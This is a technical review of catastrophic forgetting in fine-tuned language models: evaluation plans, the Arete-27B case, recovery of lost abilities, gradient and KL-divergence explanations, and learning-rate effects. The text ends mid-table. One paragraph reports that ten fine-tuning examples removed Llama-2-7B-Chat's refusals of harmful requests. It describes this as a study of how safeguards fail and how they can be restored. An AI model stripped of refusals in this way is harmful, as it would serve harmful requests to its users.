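1. Before training, choose a test for the target domain and separate tests for instruction following, language fidelity, fluency, general knowledge and refusals. Write down how large a loss in each would be acceptable.
2. Run the parent twice and the fine-tuned model once on the same questions, with the same template and settings, and save every reply.
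3. Count the answers that changed in each direction, and compare those counts with the changes between the parent's own two runs.
4. Give each reply a strict and a lenient score, and report how often the requested form was missing.
5. Repeat the training with at least two more seeds.
6. Ask native readers to compare a sample of replies without telling them which model wrote which.

A developer can plot the results on small charts, one for each ability that might suffer. The horizontal axis shows the gain in the target domain, the vertical axis shows the loss, and each point is a training run. On the chart for instruction following, the Qwen3-8B model that Thinking Machines trained on company documents alone would appear at a gain of 25 points and a loss of 40. The version trained with 30% chat data would appear at 18 and 6. The developer can discard any model that gains less and loses more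 than another. Here the model that gains more also loses more, so the choice depends on how much the company values each ability.

### The plan applied to Arete-27B

Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) is a good case for this plan because the company published its test and training data along with the model. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B often evaded politically sensitive questions or repeated the Chinese government's position, and Nous Research used SFT to change that. According to *Nous Research Releases Arete-27B* (Razzaq, 2026), the training set contained 29,236 answers from another open-weight model, and the training changed all the weights that handle language.

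To measure the target, the company wrote 803 prompts, each with two to four facts that a good answer should contain, and removed any prompts that overlapped with these from the training data. A language model from another company judged the answers without being told which model had written them. The judge could flag an answer as propaganda only if it quoted the phrase that adopted the official line.

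| | Qwen3.8-27B | Arete-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that adopt the official line | 22% | 0.9% |
| Average score for facts, out of 5 | 2.32 | 2.98 |
| Answers that score 0 for facts | 359 of 803 | 216 of 803 |
| Hermes Bench | 65.77% | 65.60% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67% | 70% |

The fall from 22% to 0.9% is far too large to be noise in the answers. The gain in facts is harder to interpret because of the scoring rule. An answer that states two of three required facts scores 4 if it leaves out the third, but 0 if it contradicts it. So some of the gain could come from the model no longer repeating the official line, without it stating any more facts. An answer could also add a false accusation against the Chinese government and lose no points, as long as it got the required facts right.

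To check for damage, Razzaq reports the two general tests at the bottom of the table. Nous Research treats the small drop on Hermes Bench as noise and doesn't claim the rise on Terminal-Bench as an improvement, which seems right for differences this small. Terminal-Bench consists of tasks at a computer's command line, and a model that often ignored instructions would probably do badly on it, so the result is mildly reassuring. But neither test isolates instruction following or fluency. The company ran the 803 prompts five times and reports a standard deviation of 0.03 in the fact score, but it repeated only the answering, not the training.

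The largest gap in the tests is language coverage. PyTorchKR's *Arete-27B* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum, points out that all training and test prompts were in English and that Nous Research published no results for Chinese or Korean. English-only training nearly stopped the nutrition models from replying in other languages, so it's worth checking whether Arete still answers Chinese questions in fluent Chinese. It's also unknown whether the propaganda disappears when the question is in Chinese. The weights, prompts and scoring scripts are public, so anyone with enough computing power could translate the 803 prompts and run both models on them.

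## Whether the lost ability is erased or only unused

The fine-tuning may have destroyed what the pump company's model needs to write good German, or the model may still have it but no longer use it. If the ability is still there, a different prompt or a little training might bring it back. Otherwise, the company would have to teach the model to write good German again.

An ability is erased if the fine-tuned weights give the model no advantage over a comparable model that never had the ability. It is unused if the weights still hold what produced it, but the model's computation now leads to some other output. The two hypotheses predict different things:

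| | If erased | If unused |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of recovery | The same as for a comparable model that never had the ability | Lower |
| Changed prompts | No wording brings it back | Some wording may |
| Requests unlike the fine-tuning data | It fails there too | It may still work there |

The usual argument that most lost abilities are only unused runs as follows:

1. An erased ability should cost as much to relearn as it did to learn.
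2. A small amount of training, on data without the test answers, restores the ability.
3. So the fine-tuning had not erased it.

### Facts that return untaught

The best evidence that lost facts can return without being taught again comes from Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday and a university, and trained a new model on statements about 100,000 of them. Next they fine-tuned it on questions about the same people, and then on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of 62,500 training steps.

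To find out whether the old facts had survived, Zheng and colleagues retrained copies of the model for one epoch on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. A copy from step 150 got nearly all of the held-out questions right, and a copy from the end of training got 96%. The retraining data didn't contain the held-out answers, so the facts must still have been in the weights. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. In their view, the model had lost its "task alignment", the ability to apply its knowledge to that kind of question. But half of the old questions is a lot of data, and the experiment doesn't show whether a small amount would be enough.

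In a second experiment, ten examples designed to make Llama-2-7B-Chat fully obedient cut its refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals then raised the rate to about 99%. However, the parent model had written those refusals, so they may have taught the behaviour again. Refusals are short and similar, so ten might be enough to teach even a model that had never refused anything. The test also includes only harmful requests, so a model that refuses everything would score 100%.

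The same objection applies to other repairs. Thinking Machines used on-policy distillation to recover instruction following, with the parent model as the teacher. *HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) brought fine-tuned models back to 93.4% of their parents' average general score, but its method learns its repairs from labelled general examples.

Training on an unrelated task avoids this objection. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on eight tasks in sequence, retesting it on the earlier tasks after each new one. They trained it on NumGLUE-cm immediately after ScienceQA.

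| Test | Right after training on it | After ScienceQA | After NumGLUE-cm | After all eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-STANCE (classifying opinions) | 56.6 | 0.0 | 41.8 | 45.9 |
| FOMC (finance) | 71.3 | 0.0 | 62.4 | 56.4 |
| ScienceQA | 59.3 | 59.3 | 24.5 | 23.9 |
| NumGLUE-cm (arithmetic) | 65.3 | – | 65.3 | 27.2 |

The FOMC score returned from 0 to 62.4 after training on arithmetic problems, which teach nothing about finance, so the model can't have relearned the ability from them. Guessing should score above zero on this kind of test, so the 0 suggests that the model had been answering in a form the scoring program rejected. The ScienceQA and NumGLUE-cm scores stayed low, and the table can't show why. The training may have erased those abilities, or they may have survived without any later task bringing them back.

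### How much quick relearning proves

A model that already knows a language and many facts learns a new fact far faster than an untrained network would, so even an erased fact could return quickly. A fine-tuned model's relearning speed should therefore be compared with how fast a similar model learns the fact for the first time, not with how fast an untrained network does.

Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, made this comparison with 576 invented facts, such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". One copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B learned the fact. A control copy saw the name and the answer equally often, but never together, and a third copy learned a wrong answer. Zhou then trained all three copies on about 3,000 new facts, which made the model much less likely to recall the old ones. Finally, Zhou taught all three the correct fact.

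The copy that had once known the fact relearned it slightly faster than the control. Learning a new fact took about four updates, and prior knowledge reduced that by about 0.7 of an update, or 18%. The copy that had learned a wrong answer had no advantage, so the speedup seems to come from having known the fact rather than from practice with that kind of question.

So recovering a fact in four updates is not by itself evidence that the fact survived. The small saving doesn't show that most of the fact was gone either, because the model that had learned it still favoured the right answer more than the control did. Zhou couldn't make the model forget completely without wrecking it. One attempt came close, but it pushed both copies to chance level and raised perplexity to about 1,900.

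*Lost but not erased* (2026) applies a relearning test to speech models trained first on one language and then on another. It retrains them on the first language and counts the steps they need to reach a set accuracy. It then swaps layers between models to find which ones make relearning faster.

### Recovery without retraining

If a lost ability returns without retraining, fine-tuning did not erase it. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024), Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed that a model infers its task from the prompt, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the new task. When they made prompts look less like the fine-tuning data, for instance by translating them from English into another language, some lost abilities returned. Later researchers looked for the same effect inside the network.

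Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, gave models prompts with worked examples of a task. They found the ten attention heads (units that carry information between tokens) that most influenced whether the answer was right. The sum of these heads' average outputs is the task's function vector. Adding it to the model's internal state at one layer pushes the model towards doing that task.

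The researchers fine-tuned four assistants on series of new tasks and tested them on older ones, including HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. Adding the original model's function vector for HellaSwag raised the score by 7.3 points on average, although they report the best result from five layers, which slightly inflates the gain. Subtracting the new task's vector raised one model's score from 39.5 to 49.1. This result is more convincing because the subtracted vector came from the fine-tuned model, so the edit added nothing from the original. But the recovery was incomplete, since all four original models had scored at least 57.9. Either some of the ability was gone, or the edit was too crude to restore the rest.

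Jiang and colleagues also found that adding examples to the prompt, which is meant to help, can lower a fine-tuned model's score. After Llama-2-7B-Chat had trained on a series of classification tasks, its HellaSwag score fell from 58 to 47 without examples in the prompt, but from 59 to 24 with five examples. They think fine-tuning distorted how the model infers the task from examples. So an ability clearly survived if changing the prompt restores it, but it may still be there even if changing the prompt doesn't help.

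For facts, the clearest evidence of this kind comes from Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a small research model, on new facts until its recall of old ones dropped. They then split the change in each weight matrix into components and subtracted the largest. This restored most of the old facts, while subtracting a random component of the same size had no effect.

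Subtracting part of the change probably didn't put the facts back, even though it moves the weights back towards the parent. A single component can only push a layer's output along one line, so it can hardly have stored many separate facts. Once the fine-tuned model had learned some new facts, it also recalled fewer old ones than the edited model did at the same accuracy on the new ones, so the edit did more than rewind the training.

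### Quick suppression and slow erasure

Palit and colleagues describe two processes. Early in fine-tuning, the network's internal states for all facts shift together towards the new answers. This hides the old facts but barely changes what distinguishes one from another. Meanwhile, smaller changes specific to each fact build up and slowly erase it.

The quick loss can even reverse by itself. When the new facts were random details about invented people, recall of the old facts recovered as training continued, even though the training data contained none of the old facts. Recall never recovered when the new facts named the makers of real products. Palit and colleagues suggest that the kind of product is a clue to the kind of maker, so the common shift stayed useful for the new answers and training never reversed it.

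In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small networks that had learned an artificial grammar, and measured separately what the networks stopped writing and what they stopped understanding. The grammar had several equivalent ways to write each symbol, and the fine-tuning data used only some of them. The networks quickly stopped writing the missing forms, but still understood them when they appeared earlier in a text. That understanding faded only after far more training.

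The learning rate affected the two losses differently. With the optimiser in these experiments, each update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, η. Updates that all push the same way move it by about η × t in t steps. Random updates partly cancel out, so they move it by only about η × √t. The number of steps needed to move a distance d is therefore:

steady push: t = d / η

random drift: t = d² / η²

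Halving the learning rate doubles the training time before the model loses the old behaviour and quadruples the time before it loses the understanding behind it. Runs at three learning rates matched this scaling. A lower learning rate therefore gives a developer more time to stop training while the old ability is unused but still intact.

A small model trained on English and French behaved similarly. After fine-tuning on English only, it stopped writing French long before the hundredth update, and its internal handling of French broke down only after that. If French text returned to the training data before the breakdown, the model recovered its French at once, but relearning was much harder afterwards. The 100-update figure applies only to this small model, but the order of events matters more generally. A model can stop using a language long before losing it, but enough further training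 does erase it.

### The Greek models' losses

Kirouane and Petrocheilos checked whether the models they had taught to reason in Greek had really lost any abilities. The apparent loss in common sense disappeared when they asked the models to answer with only a letter. Gpt-OSS was the hardest case, so they added 2% more training examples that gave an answer in the requested form without any reasoning.

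| Gpt-OSS | Parent | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with the extra examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine Greek tests | 61.2 | 53.9 | 58.0 |
| Average of five English tests | 75.7 | 68.0 | 76.7 |
| Greek replies without the requested answer line | about 4% | 70% | 26% |

The extra examples recovered the whole English loss and reduced the Greek loss from 7.3 to 3.2 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that most of the damage was to the form of the answer. Form can't be the whole explanation, because these 14 tests only compare the probabilities the model gives to the answer options, so a missing final line can't lower its score. The extra examples may have made the model more likely to answer without reasoning first. They are very unlikely to have taught it the subjects of 14 tests, so the knowledge behind the recovered points was probably still there.

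The remaining 3.2 points are more likely to reflect real forgetting. The largest loss was on the Greek version of MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, where the score fell from 55.5 to 45.4. The score on Greek HellaSwag rose by 9.2 points. These results come from single training runs, and no experiment tested whether the missing knowledge could return.

The Greek averages of the other three models stayed level or rose. On the English MMLU, however, the two Nvidia models fell from 69.9 to 60.5 and from 75.8 to 69.7, and even the repaired Gpt-OSS fell from 70.8 to 65.8. Gains on commonsense tests hide these losses in the averages. The MMLU results don't support the claim in the study's summary that "nothing was forgotten".

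Kirouane and Petrocheilos accept one loss as genuine: the models often left out the answer line the prompt asked for. But further training with rewards that a program computed from the model's own replies cut Qwen's rate of missing lines from 24% to 2.5%, while random rewards had no effect. Such training can only strengthen something the model already does some of the time, so Qwen had kept the ability to write the line.

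### Facts, grammar and instructions

Held-out questions work well as a test for facts, because one fact rarely implies another. If the pump company retrains its model on half of the facts it lost and the other half also returns, the training can't have taught the second half. The test doesn't work for grammar, because every German sentence gives practice in German endings, or for instruction following, because ten replies in the right format may be enough to teach the format. For these abilities, only a comparison with a model that never had them can show whether retraining recovered them or taught them again.

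Instruction following also differs from the other two because it consists of doing something on request. The early Qwen model that did not switch its reasoning language when asked could still use English, but the user making the request gets the same result whether the model's ability to follow instructions is erased or only unused.

The strongest evidence that lost abilities are only unused comes from studies of facts. So does the strongest evidence that they are erased, because slow changes to the weights can destroy facts one at a time. The experiment with French suggests that something similar happens to whole languages. None of these studies tested the recovery of grammar separately, so it's unclear whether case endings survive longer than rare facts.

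To show that an ability was erased, researchers would have to find that the fine-tuned model relearns it from the same examples at the same speed as a matched model that never had it, and that no changed prompt or internal edit puts the fine-tuned model ahead. For facts, the pump company could get close to this test by comparing lost facts with invented ones of the same kind and difficulty. For German, it would need a copy of its assistant that had never seen any German, and nobody is likely to train one just for this. Researchers can build such matched pairs only with small models, so it may be impossible to settle completely whether a large assistant's German has been erased or is only unused.

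## Why training on one domain changes behaviour elsewhere

The pump company trained its model only on English answers, but the model's German got worse. The same weights produce every reply, so an update that changes one reply also changes others, including replies to prompts that look unrelated.

*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) shows that a model can learn a new task without forgetting old ones if the loss also covers old training text or text the model itself generated. So the damage depends on how the fine-tuning text changes the weights and on what that text leaves out, and doesn't seem to come from a lack of capacity in the model.

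### The push from a single token

As a formula, the softmax function gives token i, with score zᵢ, the probability:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (sum over all tokens j of exp(zⱼ))

Let y be the target, the token that the training answer contains. The loss on it is:

−log p_y = −z_y + log(sum over all tokens j of exp(zⱼ))

The gradient for a score is the derivative of this loss with respect to that score. The first term contributes −1 if token i is the target and 0 otherwise. The second contributes exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum, which is pᵢ again. So:

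gradient for zᵢ = pᵢ − tᵢ

Here tᵢ is 1 for the target token and 0 for every other token. Training moves the scores against the gradient, so it raises the target's score and lowers each other token's score in proportion to that token's probability.

| Probability of the target | Loss | Gradient for the target's score | Gradients for all other scores, added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
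| 0.01 | 4.605 | −0.99 | +0.99 |

The surprising token contributes a gradient 9.9 times as large as the expected one's. A hundred tokens with a probability of 0.99 together contribute about as much as one token with a probability of 0.01, and only if their gradients all point in the same direction. Optimisers rescale the gradient only after adding up the tokens in a batch, so the surprising tokens still have the most influence on the update.

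### How the push reaches other prompts

In the last layer, the score of token i is zᵢ = wᵢ · h. Here h is the network's internal state, a long list of numbers computed from the text so far, and wᵢ holds the weights for that token. The gradient for wᵢ is therefore (pᵢ − tᵢ) × h. Now take a different prompt with internal state h′. After one update with learning rate η, the score of the same token on that prompt has changed by:

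change in zᵢ = −η × (pᵢ − tᵢ) × (h · h′)

The product h · h′ is large when the two internal states are similar. The states at the start of an English reply about grease and a German one are probably similar, since both replies are an assistant's answer about the same bearing. An update that makes the English word "lithium" more likely in the English reply will then also make it more likely in the German one. Training also changes the earlier layers, which makes the spread harder to calculate but doesn't stop it.

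### Unsure tokens and confident conflicts

A token can be surprising for two reasons. The model may have had no idea what came next, or it may have been sure of something else. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, argue that the second kind does most of the damage. They separate the two by entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability:

H = −(sum over all tokens i of pᵢ × log pᵢ)

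Suppose a model gives the target token a probability of 0.01. If 99 other tokens also have 0.01 each, the entropy is 4.6 nats, and the prediction is highly uncertain. If one other token has 0.98 and a third has the remaining 0.01, the entropy is only 0.11 nats. Diao and colleagues call this second case a confident conflict. In their illustration, the training text contains "truncated icosahedron" where the model gave nearly all the probability to "ball". Such tokens are much more common in answers the model didn't write than in its own samples.

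To test the idea, they ignored the loss on tokens that were in the lowest 15% for both entropy and probability. General abilities then hardly fell. They also tried a gentler version that multiplies each token's loss by its entropy. After training on 19,000 mathematics solutions from a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rose from 43.8 to 66.5 on mathematics with ordinary SFT and to 65.5 with the entropy weighting. Its general average fell by 3.2 points with SFT and by 1.1 with the weighting. In GLM4-9B, the falls were 6.0 and 3.9 points, so either most of that model's decline had some other cause or the weighting was too weak to prevent it.

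Diao and colleagues attribute the damage to the size of the gradients, which they say are much larger for conflicts. The formula above only partly supports this. With a target probability of 0.01, the gradient for the target's score is −0.99 in both cases. The whole gradient, measured as the square root of the summed squares, is 0.99 in the unsure case and 1.39 in the conflict, or 40% larger. The cases differ more in how the opposing part of the gradient is distributed. In the unsure case it is spread over 99 tokens, while in the conflict nearly all of it falls on one prediction that the model had learned firmly and may need elsewhere.

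Leaving out the conflicts also has a drawback. When the researchers ignored the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, the model forgot little, but its mathematics score ended at 65.6, below the parent's score of 68.3 before any training. The pump company would have the same problem if its parent model was confident about the wrong grease. "Lithium" would then be a confident conflict, and it's the token the company most wants the model to learn.

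### RL's Razor

How far the whole model moves during fine-tuning may predict how much it forgets, without any analysis of single tokens. Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a measure of this movement that predicts forgetting under any training method. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, by SFT and by reinforcement learning, with dozens of settings. Reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers, with no penalty for moving away from the parent model. Among models with equal scores on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning scored nearly the same as the parent on six older tests, including IFEval, while those trained by SFT scored considerably worse.

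Language models are too expensive to train to the end hundreds of times, so the researchers built a toy version. A three-layer network receives an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. They first trained the network on 500 digits and 500 pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing. One version of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while another labelled even digits 0 or 4 and odd digits 1 or 5. Reinforcement learning rewarded any digit of the right parity.

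These methods can all reach a perfect score but end up at very different distances from the parent. Suppose the parent, given a 4, assigns the even digits a total probability of 0.8, of which 0.1 goes to the digit 0. The nearest perfect model keeps the proportions among the even digits and scales them to add up to 1. Its KL divergence from the parent, KL(new ‖ parent), is log(1/0.8) = 0.22. A model that always answers 0 is just as correct, but its KL divergence is log(1/0.1) = 2.30.

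Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, reinforcement learning (RL) ends at the correct model closest to the starting model, a result they call RL's Razor. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to match its labels, which can take it much further from the starting model.

The runs from every method fell on one curve when forgetting was plotted against KL(parent ‖ fine-tuned), the KL divergence between the two models, measured on the new task. Each method had about 500 runs, counting intermediate checkpoints. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve accounts for.

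| Measured change in the toy network | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, parent first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, fine-tuned model first | 0.93 |
| Size of the weight changes (three measures) | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Changes in the internal activations (two measures) | 0.52 to 0.55 |

For the language models, the KL figure was 0.71, which still indicates a strong relationship. *GFT* (2026) describes a separate experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in which SFT again moved the model furthest from its parent and caused the most forgetting.

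Shenfeld and colleagues ran another toy experiment to test whether forgetting depends on the training method or on how far the model moves from its parent. For each picture, they calculated the correct labels closest to the parent's own probabilities, then trained a model on those labels with ordinary SFT. It forgot even less than the model trained with reinforcement learning, so SFT itself isn't the problem, at least in the toy network.

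They say they can't explain why a large shift on digits should damage what the network knows about clothing. But in their experiments, training steps that moved the network further in KL also tended to point in a direction that raised the loss on clothing, as you would expect if the two tasks share weights. KL may predict forgetting better than the size of the weight changes does because many weight changes barely affect any output.

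### Retaining by Doing

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, ran a similar comparison and attribute the results to the source of the training data. They trained four Llama and Qwen assistants with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks, then tested them on the other two, on harder mathematics and on two safety tests. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was trained during SFT on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

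| Trained on | SFT: gain on the task | SFT: average loss elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain | Reinforcement learning: average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Reinforcement learning samples its answers from the current model. It often also penalises distance from the parent model and weights each answer by how it compares with others to the same prompt. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty, the results stayed about the same except for Llama models trained on instruction following. When they removed the comparison between answers, the models learned less but still forgot little. This left sampling from the current model as the remaining explanation for the low forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues reached the same conclusion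 in a different experiment, where such sampling protected old abilities even when the training ignored all wrong answers.

The samples have to be fairly fresh to prevent forgetting. When Chen and colleagues ran SFT on correct answers that the parent had written before training began, the models still forgot a lot. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct lost 14.0 points on other tasks after training on its own MMLU answers, more than the 11.9 it lost with answers from the larger Llama. Drawing new samples at the start of each epoch removed most or all of the forgetting, even though the training was still SFT.

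To explain why sampling matters, researchers simulated a model as a probability curve with two humps, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. SFT on new data stretched the curve to cover the target and drew probability away from the old hump. Reinforcement learning moved the second hump towards the target and left the first mostly in place, unless the target was very far away. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that, for such curves, SFT on new data alone reaches its lowest loss when the old hump has disappeared.

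The simulation helps intuition, but it leaves out prompts, so old and new answers compete for the same probability. In a real model, "lithium grease" doesn't take probability from a German poem, because they answer different prompts, each with its own probabilities. They compete only through the shared weights, which the simulation doesn't include. The outcome also depends on how many humps the model is given. With only one, SFT forgot slightly less than reinforcement learning.

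Chen and colleagues also doubt that KL divergence explains as much as RL's Razor says. Its correlation with forgetting was 0.52 across all their models, tasks and methods. Their KL figures range from 0.4 to 1,255 depending on the task, so pooling them probably understates the relationship. In the detailed results for two small models on three tasks, reinforcement learning always stayed closest to the parent and forgot least, as RL's Razor predicts. But between the two kinds of SFT, the model that stayed closer to the parent forgot more in four of six cases, which is harder to reconcile with RL's Razor than the pooled correlation is. Some of these differences are small, and each KL estimate uses only 100 examples.

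### A model trained on its own replies

Supervised fine-tuning can weaken instruction following even when the model is trained on its own outputs. Thinking Machines sampled Qwen3-32B's replies to the Tulu 3 prompts and trained the same model on them unchanged. Its score on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, fell at every practical learning rate, although the data introduced no new domain or outside author.

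Training a model on its own samples should have no effect on average. The gradient for token i is pᵢ − tᵢ, where pᵢ is the model's probability for that token and tᵢ is 1 if the token was sampled and 0 otherwise. The average of tᵢ is pᵢ, so the average gradient is zero. But individual batches differ from the average. For example, a model might answer German questions in German 99% of the time and in English 1% of the time. About 61% of batches of 50 replies contain no English reply, and training on one of these pushes the probability of English below 1%. Another 31% contain exactly one, which is 2% of the batch, and training on one of these pushes the probability up.

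One possible explanation, from Thinking Machines, is that each batch moves the model slightly in a random direction. The saved replies would then become more off-policy as training goes on, and small errors could accumulate over long replies.

Once the model has drifted, the average gradient is its current probability minus the original one, so training against that gradient pulls it back towards the original. The drift should therefore level off where this pull balances the random pushes. That roughly fits what Thinking Machines saw. With a learning rate that fell steadily to zero, the IFEval score eventually stopped falling but never recovered.

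Shi and colleagues compared training with and without the random pushes in a different setting. While teaching models new facts, they also trained them on the parent's own replies to general instructions. One version learned from the sampled tokens, and the other matched the parent's full probabilities, which exerts no push where the two models already agree. General scores fell by an average of 3.1 points with sampled tokens and 2.4 with full probabilities. The random pushes seem to have done little harm over the 300 updates, so something else may have contributed to Qwen3-32B's loss.

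Instruction following may be unusually easy to disturb. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on chemistry texts after it had undergone SFT. Loss then rose most on the SFT examples that were least familiar to the base model. Much of what IFEval tests, such as ending an email with an exact sentence, is probably rare in web text, and models learn it late.

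The own-samples result is compatible with RL's Razor, because the KL divergence from the original model grew while IFEval fell. It's harder to reconcile with the idea that confident conflicts cause nearly all forgetting, since a model's own samples contain so few such conflicts.

### Answer formats as habits

Training a model on short, ordinary answers can badly damage its performance on other tasks. In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022), a model learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, always answering "True" or "False". After 300 updates, it gave one of those answers to 90% of trivia questions. After 500, it did the same for more than 99% of requests to translate English into German, even though the prompt contained an example translation.

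The gradient formula suggests why a format spreads so fast. The pump company's answers name different greases, bolts and pressures, so their gradients for those words partly cancel out. But all 5,000 answers are in English and end after a few words, so the gradients that favour English and early stopping add up from batch to batch. They also act at points that every conversation shares, such as the first word of a reply. The short-answer models of Shi and colleagues, whose IFEval replies shrank from 190 words to 20, fit this explanation well. Their scores fell by an average of 35 points on tests that required a written answer, but by only 0.4 on MMLU, which the study scored by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. On a set of hard reasoning problems, the share of replies in which the scoring program found no answer rose from 6% to 45%.

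*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) describes this narrowing to one format as forgetting that often happens early and may leave deeper knowledge intact. This matches the fast, reversible losses found in the studies of whether forgotten abilities survive.

### What 1,070 fine-tuned models have in common

Most of these experiments involve a handful of models, but Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained 1,070 for *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape …*. They started from 12 base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and used ten English datasets, most with 1,000 examples, covering general chat, programming, mathematics and older language tasks.

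The best predictor of improvement was the perplexity of the training data under the raw model. Low-perplexity data, to which the model already assigned high probability, led to larger gains across the tests, as one would expect if surprising tokens disturb a model most. Example length and the similarity between training and test topics were weaker predictors. The datasets that lowered most scores came from FLAN, a collection of older language tasks that mostly call for short answers, so the lower scores are also consistent with a format habit.

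The weights changed most in the upper layers, but the changes that correlated best with improvement were in layers about 60% of the way from input to output. Harada and colleagues suggest that most of the useful adaptation happens in the middle layers, and that developers could try training only those.

This evidence is indirect for the pump company because Harada and colleagues measured gains in raw models, which had no assistant training to lose. The correlation also doesn't establish that changes in the middle layers caused the gains. Low perplexity isn't enough as a goal, because a company that wants to add new facts needs at least some text that its model predicts poorly.

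### Which explanations compete

Answers that a model didn't write itself contain more tokens to which it assigns low probability. Training on these tokens causes larger weight updates, which increase the model's KL divergence from the original. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on the same worked solutions, written by Qwen3-32B, caused much broader forgetting in Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT than in Qwen3-14B-Base, which is closely related to Qwen3-32B. However, Gemma had already been trained as an assistant and Qwen3-14B-Base had not, so Gemma may also have had more learned behaviour to lose.

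Either format habits or surprising tokens could explain the harm to the short-answer models. If surprising tokens caused most of it, giving them less weight should help. Shi and colleagues tested a method that multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability, p. The models learned only 2.9 points of new knowledge, compared with 15.2 for ordinary SFT, and forgot slightly more. Under this weighting, the push on the target token's score is p × (1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.5. In the grease example, that was the probability of ending the reply. So the method may well weaken the learning of new facts while preserving the push towards short answers. With the long mathematics solutions of Diao and colleagues, the same method caused less forgetting than SFT in one model and more in two, so weighting by probability alone isn't a reliable test of their theory either.

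Researchers disagree most about whether distance from the parent model causes forgetting or only accompanies it. If it's a cause, penalizing KL divergence during training should protect the model. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) added such a penalty while training Qwen3-8B on finance and science questions. A weak penalty changed little, and a strong one could reduce learning without preserving the old abilities. Shi and colleagues found that the effect depends on which text the penalty is applied to. It barely helped when applied to the new domain's answers, with IFEval falling 43 points instead of 45. When it was applied to the parent's replies to general instructions, IFEval fell only about 3 points. KL divergence on the new task therefore looks more like a measure of how far training has moved the model than a cause of the damage.

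Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Drift-Constrained Optimization* that the same amount of drift from the parent model can have different effects, depending on which behaviour it changes. They trained Qwen3-8B on 300,000 science questions with bare answers, and its reasoning got worse as it drifted. When they updated only certain layers, several combinations improved the science scores and kept the general abilities. They found these combinations by trial and error, so a developer can't tell in advance which layers will work for another model.

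KL divergence from the parent model on old prompts may not reliably show how much a model has forgotten. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that, for small updates, this divergence limits how much the loss on an old task can rise. But *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) measured it on old tasks and found that a reinforcement-learning model had moved further from the parent than an SFT model, yet had kept more of the parent's abilities. The reinforcement-learning model also kept about 68% of the attention heads that the parent used for the science questions, compared with 52% after SFT. The study covered one 3-billion-parameter model, and its reinforcement learning began from the SFT model instead of the parent, so the comparison isn't clean. Still, a model can diverge a lot and keep its abilities, because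 it can reword every answer and still get the answers right. A very small change can also make a model fail a test, for example if it adds a comma to a reply that must not contain any.

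## Preventing the damage during training

The easiest way to limit forgetting is to lower the learning rate, because the developer only has to change one number. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, suspect that earlier studies found heavy losses partly because they used learning rates that were too high, such as 5 × 10⁻⁶ or 2 × 10⁻⁵. At 1 × 10⁻⁶, the models they trained kept far more of their general abilities and learned the target domain almost as well.

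### Smaller steps

Lin and colleagues chose two tasks that open-weight models handle badly. In MedCalc, the model reads a short patient note and must produce a clinical figure, such as a risk score. Its 10,100 training examples include worked reasoning. In ESCI, the model reads a shopping query and must classify a product as an exact match, a substitute, a complement or irrelevant. From each run they kept the checkpoint with the best domain score, as a company probably would, and only then tested its general abilities. The general score is the average of results on IFEval, school mathematics and programming.

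| MedCalc | Domain, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Domain, rate 1 × 10⁻⁶ | General, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | General, rate 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
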